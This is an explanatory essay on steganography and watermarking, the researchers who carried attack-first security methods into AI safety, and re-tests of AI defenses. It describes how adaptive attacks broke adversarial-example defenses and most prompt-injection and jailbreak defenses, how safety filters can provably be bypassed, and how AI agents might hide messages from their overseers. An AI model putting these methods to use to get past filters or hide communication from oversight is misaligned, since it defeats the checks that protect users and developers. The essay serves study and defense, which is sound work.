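The simplest way to hide a message in a picture is to overwrite the last bit of each pixel's brightness. This can turn a brightness of 100 into 101, or 101 into 100, but never 101 into 102. If a picture has 900 pixels of brightness 100 and 700 of brightness 101, a long message will leave about 800 of each. In 1999 Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann published a test that looks for these nearly equal counts. Westfeld then designed a method called F5 that avoids producing them, and within about a year Jessica Fridrich's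 group at Binghamton had found a way to detect F5 too.

The Break Our Steganographic System (BOSS) contest of 2010–2011 tested a more careful method, HUGO. HUGO hides the message mainly in grass, foliage and other rough textures, where a changed pixel is hard to detect even statistically. Its designers, who also ran the contest, had found that it could carry a message seven times as long as an older method could at the same risk of detection. Contestants got about 9,000 images for training, then had to identify which of 1,000 others contained hidden messages, as roughly half did.

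Fridrich's group won by classifying 80.3 percent of the images correctly, where guessing would give about 50 percent. It measured many thousands of statistics about how neighboring pixels relate and combined many simple classifiers to interpret them. The group developed this into a general tool called a rich model. Steganographers used what they had learned to design methods that also avoid clean edges, where a pixel is easy to predict from its neighbors. Steganalysts responded with neural networks that learn which patterns to look for.

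In 2013 Andrew Ker of Oxford and seven colleagues, including Fridrich and Bas, wrote in *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World* that most published results in their field, including their own, held only under laboratory conditions. Contestants in BOSS knew the hiding method, the length of the messages and roughly how many images contained one, but an investigator searching real traffic may know none of these, and the pictures come from many cameras and editing programs.

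The organizers of the 2018–2019 ALASKA contest had noticed that researchers were designing methods to suit the uniform BOSS images. To partly address this, they used pictures from many sources, several hiding methods and color JPEGs, the format of most photographs online (Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas, 2019, *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge*). Contestants now had to rank the test images by how likely they were to hide a message, and the organizers measured how many hidden messages each team would miss if it wrongly flagged 5 percent of the innocent images.

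In the official results of ALASKA (2019), the winning team, from Binghamton, missed 25.2 percent of the images with hidden messages, and the runner-up, from Shenzhen University, missed 51.6 percent. Part of the winners' advantage came from a flaw they had found in JPEGs of the highest quality. When such an image is decompressed, its brightness values are close to whole numbers, but a hidden message scatters them. The winning team's slides, *Modern Steganalysis*, report that this test is 99.99 percent accurate.

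ALASKA was more realistic than BOSS, but even its winning detector would be of little use for searching the internet. If 100 of a million pictures contained messages, the detector at the contest's setting would find about 75 of them and wrongly flag about 50,000 pictures without messages. Set to catch only half the messages, it would still raise about 7,100 false alarms, or 142 for every message it found.

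These tools still work against schemes whose designers ignore them. Some recent neural networks hide a whole picture inside another of the same size. Mallet and Bas (2026) found that a rich model, the type of detector that came out of BOSS, identifies the pictures containing hidden ones with more than 99 percent accuracy. The extraction networks also use no key, so the method breaks Kerckhoffs's rule.

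### How much a message can safely hide

Theorists meanwhile worked out what perfect hiding would require. In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed comparing two probability distributions: P, which describes innocent pictures or letters, and Q, which describes those with a message inside. He measured the gap between them by their relative entropy:

D(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) · log₂[P(x)/Q(x)]

If D is zero, the distributions are identical and no warden can do better than guessing. If D is at most ε, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the hidden messages, which is 93 percent for ε = 0.1. This guarantee holds however much computing power the warden has.

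Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn (2002) adapted the definition to wardens with realistic computing power. In their version, a system is secure if no efficient program can tell the two kinds of letter apart noticeably better than by guessing. They also showed how to build such a system. Alice encrypts her message so that it looks like random bits. For each bit, she draws ordinary letters at random until a function that depends on the secret key outputs that bit, which takes two draws on average. She sends that letter, and Bob applies the same function to recover the bit. A warden who could spot her letters could also break the function, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

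Perfect security requires Alice to draw covers, the innocent-looking objects that carry the message, from a source that exactly matches the pattern the warden expects. Nobody has such a source for photographs. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* starts from the premise that neither side knows the statistics of real media perfectly, and that perfectly secure systems for such media will probably never exist.

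Imperfect systems obey the square-root law. A warden adds up small statistical oddities across a picture, much as a watermark detector adds up its evidence. If Alice changes m of n pixels, the total grows in proportion to m, while the picture's natural variation grows as √n. The warden's score is therefore proportional to m/√n, and Alice can keep it from rising only if m grows no faster than √n. A picture with four times as many pixels can safely carry only about twice the message, so the share of pixels she can use shrinks as pictures get larger. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker et al., 2008) tested this prediction on three real hiding methods, and *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) still described it as a robust rule of thumb.

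### Why ciphers reached trusted standards and watermarks did not

The difference arose partly because watermarking researchers agreed less than cryptographers did on what counted as a break, though they attacked their schemes just as energetically. In 2007, Hopper, Molnar and Wagner observed in *From Weak to Strong Watermarking* that researchers had proposed and broken many watermarks but had paid little attention to defining security formally. The same attack could therefore count as a break in one contest but not in another, depending on how much damage to the picture the rules allowed.

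Better definitions would not have been enough, because a watermark designer has much less room for a safety margin than a cipher designer. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key, with almost no effect on users. Doubling the score in the watermark formula takes either a mark twice as strong, which people may notice, or four times as many samples. Neither helps much if the attacker can misalign the detector. The marked picture must also still be one that people want to look at, and the attacker can then make any further change that people will tolerate. Nobody has a complete mathematical description of those changes. For AI output, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) proved in *Watermarking in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under assumptions they consider natural.

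Steganographers also lack a good description of pictures, so they have no equivalent of AES either. But if they suspect that a new detector is better than the last, they can shorten the message and use the square-root law to estimate roughly how much that will help. A film's owner can't do this, because even a one-bit watermark must survive whatever pirates do to the copy.

Watermarks can still work where nobody is trying hard to remove them. Petitcolas and colleagues gave the example of checking which recordings a radio station has played, where the mark needs to survive only accidental distortion. If attackers are likely, the owner can run the detector as a central service and limit how often anyone uses it. This slows sensitivity attacks, but the public must then rely on the service to find out whether a mark is there.

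## Who brought these methods into AI safety, and by what routes?

David Wagner, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on both ciphers and watermarks. He helped design the Twofish cipher and was one of the three researchers who observed in 2007 that the watermarking field had neglected formal definitions of security. He also supervised the doctorate of Nicholas Carlini, whose career is the best-documented route from computer security into AI safety.

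Carlini changed fields and took his methods with him. Other researchers worked on AI problems while keeping their university posts, and some ideas reached people who had never trained in the older fields. Counting only those who changed jobs would therefore miss much of the influence.

### Wagner's student

Carlini earned both his degrees at Berkeley, where Wagner mentored him from his undergraduate years. He began his doctorate by studying buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data than it has room for and overwrites adjacent memory. He and Wagner turned to neural networks around 2015 and wrote their best-known paper on the subject in 2016. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) says he had accidentally prepared for that paper by spending the first half of his doctorate "getting really good at writing attack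 papers."

Carlini's thesis, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), follows the order that Schneier recommended to cipher designers. Carlini broke 14 published defenses against adversarial examples, then designed his own, a malware detector with a proof that nobody could fool it just by adding harmless behavior to a malicious program. This guarantee greatly reduced the detector's accuracy. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless files, it caught only 33 percent of malicious ones.

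The main technique in the 2016 paper, gradient descent, came from machine learning, where it is the standard way to train a neural network. A program works out how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats. An attacker can instead leave the weights alone and adjust the pixels of an image until the network misclassifies it. Other researchers at the time were inventing clever special-purpose attacks that fooled undefended networks but were very hard to adapt to defended ones.

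Carlini and Wagner added practices closer to those of their own field. They stated exactly how they measured a change to an image, and they compared their attack with all the earlier ones, which few authors had done.

Carlini drew the same distinction between technique and habit when he spoke to a Harvard class in 2025. Ege Cakar, a student who published an account of the class, paraphrases his answer to a question about his security background. Carlini said that none of the technical details he had learned were useful to him, but that practice in finding flaws nobody else expected was the best preparation he could have had. He added that an attacker has to be a little arrogant, enough to believe that he can find a problem that a whole company's best engineers have missed and to keep believing it through months of failure.

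Florian Tramèr had similar training. He earned his doctorate at Stanford under the cryptographer Dan Boneh and has often written attack papers with Carlini. Since 2022 he has led a research group on secure and private AI at ETH Zurich. Students in groups like his can now learn to attack AI models without first spending years on software or ciphers.

### The researchers who were there first

Carlini credits the 2016 paper mostly to luck and thinks someone else would have written it just as well. The history partly supports his view, because other people had already brought attack-first methods to machine learning. Spammers began evading filters almost as soon as the filters used machine learning. In 2006 Marco Barreno, Doug Tygar, Anthony Joseph and two colleagues at Berkeley published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which classified possible attacks on learning systems. In 2013 Battista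 Biggio of the University of Cagliari and his colleagues used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past detectors.

Carlini admits that his paper made the field seem to have begun in 2014, and that he "honestly hadn't read any" of the earlier work. Some of it came from his own department, and his thesis thanks Joseph for his advice. He doubts that reading the earlier work would have changed much, because he thinks neural networks needed new approaches. But he also says that his paper did much the same as earlier papers had done with simpler models, and that it attracted attention because neural networks had just become popular. Attack-first research on machine learning was at least ten years old when Carlini took it up, and he helped bring it to a far larger audience.

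Even then, security researchers weren't sure that the subject belonged in their field. Carlini and Wagner sent the paper to a European security conference, where one reviewer told them in a single sentence to resubmit it to a machine-learning venue. In the final reviews, reviewers complained that it lacked a "clear motivation" for studying the security of machine learning at all. Another security conference accepted it, and within five years it became the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a security conference. Carlini doesn't think this shows the paper is important, because researchers cite it more often than the papers that introduced differential and linear cryptanalysis, which he considers about 100 times more important.

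### Jobs at AI companies

Carlini joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, in 2018. Google later merged it into DeepMind, and in March 2025 he left for Anthropic. He explains why in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). He believes that research on the security and flaws of machine learning should be "open by default," because the field has much to learn in little time and no single organization can work it all out, and that scientific papers should be free of public relations and legal hedging. He thought DeepMind's leaders shared neither belief. Getting papers approved had become much harder over the years, he says, and he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules. This is only his side of the dispute, and he chose not to publish the details of his complaints.

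He considered starting a security nonprofit and had several possible funders for it. He also briefly considered a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because people inside a company that trains large models can influence their design before release. He also thought that he was better at technical work than at advising others, and that a company job would be easier to leave if it went badly.

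Before accepting, he spent more than 20 hours talking to people there, from the founders to junior researchers. As he understood it, Anthropic kept its methods for training models and building products to itself but published its safety research, because it believed safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. He advised readers, "Never trust a company completely." He had committed to only a year but was still at Anthropic in April 2026, when he discussed using AI to find software flaws in Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026).

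He wanted to prevent attacks that were already possible with existing models, so his move did not depend on a belief that superintelligent AI was near. In 2025 he wrote that he didn't expect full artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people at most tasks, within two or three years, though he was very uncertain.

OpenAI hired theorists, including Scott Aaronson, who had spent most of his career on the capabilities and limits of quantum computers and took a two-year leave from 2022 to work on alignment there. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, he recalls that the team was most excited about a set of famous theorems on checking proofs. They show how a weak but honest checker can force a powerful and untrustworthy prover to tell the truth, and the team hoped that people could check a very capable AI in a similar way. But the theorems apply only to statements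 in exact mathematical form, and nobody knows how to put "this AI will be nice" in that form. Aaronson's best-known contribution was instead a method for watermarking a chatbot's text, which OpenAI never deployed.

Boaz Barak, a theorist who co-wrote the impossibility proof for strong watermarks, joined OpenAI in 2024 and continued to teach at Harvard. He and Aaronson came from a tradition of definitions and proofs and had not become known for breaking ciphers, so their moves are weaker evidence than Carlini's that attack-first methods spread through hiring. Aaronson says progress in alignment has come almost entirely from trying things and seeing what works. After several years, he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could add, only a collection of problems where their perspective seemed to help.

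AI companies also have dedicated attack teams. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests AI systems to find out what they can do and builds prototype defenses against the risks it finds.

### Theorists who stayed in universities

Shafi Goldwasser, who received the 2012 Turing Award for helping to give cryptography a mathematical foundation, is a professor at MIT and a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. She has worked on AI without joining an AI company. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that she first wanted to apply cryptographic tools to alignment but could not work out what the word meant. She said "I don't even know what that means" about the definition she had read, which was agreement with human values.

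She and her colleagues made progress on a narrower problem, whether filters can block dangerous requests before they reach a chatbot. A filter has to be smaller and faster than the model it protects, and a cryptographer will look to exploit that difference. They proved, under certain assumptions, that someone can always get a dangerous request past such a filter.

A few months later, a group led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley showed that a simple version of this worked on several commercial chatbots. "We didn't really use any actual cryptography," Fairoze told Quanta. "We just were inspired by it." The group approached the problem as cryptographers would, but its practical attack didn't require cryptographic theory.

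Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of differential cryptanalysis, also studied neural networks as an academic at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. He has written about why adversarial examples exist and how an attacker can copy a network by querying it. His work is the most direct link between the codebreaking of the 1980s and attacks on AI, because he brought an experienced cryptanalyst's techniques as well as outlook.

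Aaronson has returned to the University of Texas at Austin, where a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) pays for a group on theory and alignment. He wants the group to be a "theory consulting shop" to which alignment researchers can bring their problems. One such problem came from Paul Christiano, then of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, who asked whether, whenever a network has a very unlikely property, there is a short proof that it does. Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have worked out which kinds of network the question makes sense for. This problem moved from AI safety to theory without anyone having to change fields.

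### Watermarks and hidden messages

Teddy Furon, who helped design Broken Arrows, had the shortest route into AI safety because he already built the kind of watermark that AI companies needed. He works at Inria, the French computer science institute, and has developed watermarks for AI-generated images with researchers at Meta. Pierre Fernandez did his doctorate with both organizations under Furon's supervision, then led the work on Videoseal at Meta. Gesny and Giboulot therefore compared a watermark that Furon helped design with one that his former student led the work on.

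Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford came to steganography from machine learning. He had trained in systems where several AI agents learn together, and he wanted to know whether such agents could hide messages from the people overseeing them. He and his colleagues adopted Cachin's definition of perfect hiding, which had been available for more than 20 years, and found a way to meet it using the output of language models.

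### Courses, mentors and a government institute

Barak's Harvard course on AI safety teaches the older material directly. For its class on security, students read two chapters of a textbook by Ross Anderson, whose group had attacked the copyright marks of the 1990s. Barak lectured on systems that failed because they relied on secrecy, and on the hash function MD5. Researchers found the first weakness in MD5 in 1993 and broke it completely in 2004, but it was still in use in 2012, when attackers exploited it to forge a Microsoft certificate. According to Cakar, Barak said that many people in AI have not yet learned Kerckhoffs's lesson.

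Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan taught *Cryptography and Machine Learning* at MIT in spring 2026. Nine of its 26 lectures were on watermarks, adversarial examples, hidden backdoors in models, alignment and model theft. Their teaching assistant, Neekon Vafa, had recently joined Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, a former undergraduate at Aaronson's university, in pointing out technical problems in a paper on backdoors that Goldwasser had co-written. Cryptographers treat this kind of criticism as normal, and students in such a course see it firsthand.

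Mentoring reaches people who are already trying to enter AI safety. MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, lists Carlini among its people, and his profile there says that "he likes to break things." Governments have also begun to bring the fields together. Aaronson gave his talk on theory and alignment at a workshop run by the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. He used the talk to recruit students and researchers.

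### AI companies turn to cryptanalysis

By 2026 AI companies were also attacking ciphers themselves, and they needed surprisingly few cryptographers. According to Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the team behind the HAWK and AES attacks appeared to have told its model to get results and kept it working until it did. Green points out that the team was not a large group of specialists who had carefully tuned the model.

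Experts still had to check the results. Green finds that models are good at producing real results but even better at producing misleading ones that look real. An attack too slow to run, like the one on AES, needs either a specialist to check it or a computer-checked proof. If there is a proof, a specialist may still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

The companies have also adopted the cryptographers' justification. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argued on 4 December that confidence in a system should rest on its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, and that the absence of known attacks is not enough. In a joint statement with OpenAI the next day, Anthropic (2026) cited her and wrote that in cryptography "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." The two companies were defending their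 own decision to test models for this ability, so they had a reason to favor the principle. But NIST runs its competitions on the same principle.

### What slows the movement

Security and AI researchers often lack a common vocabulary. When Carlini presented an attack at CRYPTO 2020, a leading cryptography conference, he had to explain what a basic neural network was. On his home page, he advises machine-learning readers to skip that part of the recording. The MIT course likewise begins with the basics of both subjects. Some shared terms cause more trouble than unfamiliar ones because the two groups use them differently. To many security professionals, "AI security" means protecting their employer's systems and data, while AI safety researchers may also use it to mean keeping control of an AI that works against its developers.

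The fields also disagree about how much protection is enough. In his Harvard talk Carlini compared the odds that each one accepts:

| Field | Secure | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | an attack takes 2^128 steps | an attack takes 2^127 steps |
| Computer systems | an attack works once in 2^32 tries | an attack works once in 2^20 tries |
| Machine learning | an attack works half the time | an attack works every time |

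The table is partly a joke, but cryptographers who move into AI do have to accept evidence that their old field would reject. Carlini said that a cryptography conference would turn down a paper whose evidence of security was that several people on Twitter had tried for a few hours to break the scheme and failed. Cryptographers also have to get used to attacks that nobody can explain. Carlini's group once found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly made it output some of its training data, and never learned exactly why. He said that a week's work is usually enough to explain an ordinary software flaw. Barak added that it is dangerously easy to invent an explanation that sounds right but fails on the next model.

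Money has been less of an obstacle for famous researchers than for others. Carlini could choose between a company and a nonprofit with willing funders, and he acknowledged that leaving a good job over what he called a mild annoyance was a privilege. Most security professionals work for organizations that pay them to stop ransomware, data leaks and regulatory violations. Their employers also control their training budgets and have little reason to spend that money on risks to society as a whole.

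Carlini's case suggests that doubts about long-term risk, which discourage some people, needn't keep a researcher from working on AI safety. He told the Harvard class that he simply thinks of attacks that are fun and clever. He also joked that researchers in his field used to make up adversaries so they could write papers about problems that didn't exist, and said that this changed once companies put the models into use. People on the safety side can be skeptical too. Some of Aaronson's alignment colleagues told him that they cared about stopping a superintelligence from killing everyone, and not so much about catching students who use ChatGPT to write essays. He replied that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether anyone can mark an AI so that its output is always recognizable.

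### How far the two communities overlap

There seems to be no published count of how many AI safety researchers trained in cryptography or security, or of how often AI safety researchers work with people in those fields. The closest studies are *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which maps co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which maps which terms appear together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers. The second study finds four clusters of terms, the largest concerned with matters such as trust and accountability, but does not show where the researchers trained.

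The evidence is therefore an unrepresentative set of cases, drawn from well-known people who moved into AI safety successfully and often wrote about it. People who tried and gave up are much harder to find. The cases show that each of these routes exists, but not how many people have taken it or whether safety research would look very different without them.

Researchers could apply the method of *Mind the Gap!* to security and safety papers. *Mind the Gap!* studies co-authorship because it shows people working together, whereas a citation may mean very little, as Carlini's remarks about his own paper illustrate. A co-authorship map would show the long collaboration between Carlini and Tramèr, but it could easily miss the cryptographic idea that Fairoze took from someone else's paper.

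## Have strong attacks produced better defenses for AI models?

Between 2017 and 2025, Carlini and a changing group of co-authors re-tested 44 published defenses in four rounds. The first three rounds covered defenses for image classifiers, and the fourth covered defenses for chatbots. Most of the 44 gave little or no protection against an attacker who knew how they worked. One of the few exceptions, adversarial training, has improved a good deal since. Some chatbots also now take far more effort to jailbreak than earlier ones.

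### Ten detectors

By 2017 nobody had found a way to make a neural network classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detection methods proposed in the first seven papers on the subject against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know there was a detector. The second knew how the detector had been trained without having a copy of it, so this attacker could train a substitute and hope that whatever fooled the substitute would also fool the original. The third had a full copy of the detector.

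One detector was a network trained to put adversarial examples in their own category. On small images of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of the examples from an attacker who was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10 percent more than without the detector.

Six of the ten methods were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the unaware attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple images such as the digits. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues asked designers not to cite this study to justify testing against unaware attackers. Carlini and Wagner had included that test only to show that some detectors failed even the easiest test.

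### Gradient masking

An attacker using gradient descent on an image calculates a slope for each pixel, which shows whether making that pixel slightly brighter or darker would bring the network closer to a mistake. Together, these slopes are called the gradient. A defense masks the gradient if it makes the slopes useless to the attacker but the same adversarial examples still fool the network.

Rounding can hide the slope an attacker needs without stopping the attack. Suppose a program rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network sees it. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect, because both values round to 96, so the attacker calculates a slope of zero and learns nothing from it. But raising a pixel from 103 to 105 moves the rounded value from 96 to 112, and enough of these jumps can still fool the network. To find them, the attacker can leave out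 the rounding when calculating the slope and put it back when testing the altered picture. The slope is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps usually produces a picture that fools the network.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this problem was common. Nine of the papers accepted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, described defenses that were meant to withstand a fully informed attacker but came without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly, without changing the images more than each paper allowed.

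Some of the seven defenses altered each image at random before classifying it, so the slope was different every time. The researchers dealt with this by averaging the slope over many random alterations. Other defenses put the image through a long chain of calculations that made the slope shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The researchers got around this by rewriting the problem in terms of different variables.

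Designers can often tell when a defense is masking gradients. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who can only submit images and see the answers. If he does worse, the gradients are probably misleading. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. An attacker who may change images as much as he likes can turn them all the same gray, so a test in which he doesn't always succeed is flawed.

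### Why attacks must be combined for each input

Masking also affects how researchers should combine their results, because a defense may block one attack on some images and a different attack on others. Suppose a designer tries two attacks on ten images. Attack A fools the model on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 8. If the designer reports the attacks separately, the model seems 60 percent robust against A and 50 percent robust against B. But a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. The model resists both attacks only on images 9 and 10, so its robust accuracy is 20 percent.

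In the guide by Carlini and colleagues, the rule is to find the worst result for each input first and only then take the average:

robust accuracy = average over inputs x of [ min over attacks a of correct(x, a) ]

Here correct(x, a) is 1 if the model still classifies x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the images for each attack first and then reporting the lowest average would give 50 percent in the example. Even the 20 percent figure is only an upper limit, because a third attack might fool the model on image 9.

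### Thirteen more defenses

Designers took some of this advice. Hardly any tested their own defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the defenses had improved too. It covered thirteen defenses that illustrated different ideas, chosen from three leading machine-learning conferences so that each had already passed expert review. It reported the results for all thirteen, whether or not the attacks succeeded.

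The team's attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of every defended model, in most cases to that of an undefended model under attack. The team needed no new techniques, and its attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense, without working out how to adapt it to their own. The team showed its attacks to the designers before publishing, and all of them agreed that the attacks worked except one group, which didn't answer.

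Carlini had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) was most worried that they were still failing in the same way as before. Several papers argued at length that their results did not come from masked gradients, but all of those results did come from them.

He blamed this on three things. The first is that testing a defense properly is hard, especially for machine learning researchers who haven't learned to think like attackers. The second is a shortage of expert reviewers. Each big conference was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defenses, so a few were bound to reach reviewers who couldn't spot a weak test. As a hypothetical example, if 75 flawed papers are submitted and each has a 5 percent chance of getting no expert reviewer, about four will get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is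 98 percent.

The third is that designers have little to gain from a thorough test. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it usually has nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini didn't think anyone cheated on purpose, but good tests take time, and designers had little reason to spend it looking for flaws that could keep them from publishing. Outsiders rarely did this testing either. Carlini and colleagues had estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

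He also thought reviewers encouraged exaggeration by rejecting papers that claimed a modest improvement against a limited attacker and accepting papers that claimed, nearly always wrongly, to stop every attacker.

### Twelve defenses for chatbots

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defenses against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) considered this worse than the practice in adversarial examples research ten years earlier. They examined twelve defenses, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI assistant will follow them instead of doing what its user asked.

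Gradient attacks are less reliable on text than on images, because words can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can. The team therefore relied more on other methods. In one, a language model proposed attacks and learned from how well they worked. In another, a program kept the best attacks and had a language model write variations on them. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defenses.

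| Type of defense | Examples | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | extra wording keeps the model on its task or discourages harmful answers | above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | the model learns to resist examples of past attacks | 96–100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | a separate model flags suspicious text | above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
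| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | a secret test reveals whether the text has redirected the model | all cases for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2 percent of the attacks in a standard collection but 96 percent of the adaptive ones. The percentages for different defenses aren't strictly comparable, because the team used each designer's own testing method where it could.

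MELON shows how much it can matter whether the attacker knows a defense's design. It relies on a second run of the model with a hidden prompt. Attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95 percent of the time when the attacker did. This is another example of Kerckhoffs's principle, although MELON was already weak against attackers who didn't know its design.

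On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. This doesn't mean that a typical contestant beat the program, since hundreds of people are bound to think of things that a single program misses.

### What adversarial training achieved

The strongest survivor of the 2018 round was the version of adversarial training that Aleksander Mądry and his colleagues at MIT had developed. The idea is to attack the network throughout its training and teach it to classify the results correctly. The training program looks for the weights θ that keep the average error as small as possible even after an attacker has done his worst to each image:

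min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change to the image, which can alter each pixel by at most ε. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. The formula has the same structure as Shannon's game between the designer and the cryptanalyst. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly, so the program approximates it by running a gradient attack on the current network and repeats the attack as the weights change.

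If the attack in the inner step is weak, the network learns to resist only that weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defenses that combined adversarial training with another method gave less protection than adversarial training alone. Nasr and colleagues argue that StruQ and the other chatbot defenses trained on known attacks had a similar flaw, because their designers prepared the examples in advance instead of searching for the strongest ones during training.

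Athalye and colleagues could reduce the accuracy of Mądry's network only to 47 percent while staying within the limits its designers had set. The test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures of ten kinds of object, and the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to about 8 levels out of 255. Researchers have used almost exactly the same test ever since, which lets them measure progress.

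Researchers track how well defenses score on a public leaderboard called RobustBench. To make the scores comparable, *RobustBench* restricts which models can enter and tests them all with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no adjusting. Its organizers also invite people to submit adaptive attacks, since designers might otherwise tune their defenses to these four. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest score on the CIFAR-10 test is now 75.28 percent. An attacker could fool the best network of 2018 on 53 pictures in 100, but can fool the current record holder on about 25.

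This is real progress, but Bunzel shows that it comes with lower accuracy on ordinary, unaltered pictures. The record holder classifies 93.6 percent of them correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best undefended network. That comparison is a little unfair because the two networks have different designs. When Bunzel compared defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the defended ones scored an average of 7.6 percentage points lower on this test.

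Robust accuracy is lower on harder images. The 30 defended networks on the leaderboard for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, average 47 percent, even though the attacker may make changes only half as large as on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel counted date from 2018 to 2024, so by July 2026 the CIFAR-10 record had stood for at least a year and a half.

Adversarial training also protects a network mainly against the type of change used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this among the method's main limitations, along with the difficulty of using it on large models. A network that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail if someone rotates the picture.

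### Defenses with a proof

A certified defense comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the network classify each copy and takes the most common answer. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small change to the picture can't overturn it. When a share p of the copies gets the winning answer and the noise has strength σ, the guarantee covers every change shorter than

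r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and 90 percent of the votes, r is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The guarantee covers less than a fifth of the length of the change a RobustBench attacker may make. That attacker can change each of the 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 levels out of 255, which gives a change of length up to 1.74. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says more generally that these guarantees usually don't extend even to changes people can't see. Running the network many times for each picture also takes a lot of computation.

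Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the proofs also cover only particular pictures, usually those in the test set. A new picture has no guarantee until someone runs the calculation on it, whereas a proof in cryptography covers every message at once. But if the proof is correct and the attacker stays within the limit, no future attack can undo a certificate, a guarantee that defenses that have merely survived attacks cannot offer.

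### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's main defense against jailbreaks is a set of filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company trained the first version on artificial examples to block specific scientific knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The examples are generated from a written list of rules, or constitution, which gives the classifiers their name.

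Anthropic then paid people to try to break it with universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on a wide range of forbidden questions and so would be the most useful to someone planning serious harm. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95 of jailbreaks* reported that in the first contest, 185 people spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, competing for a $15,000 reward. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

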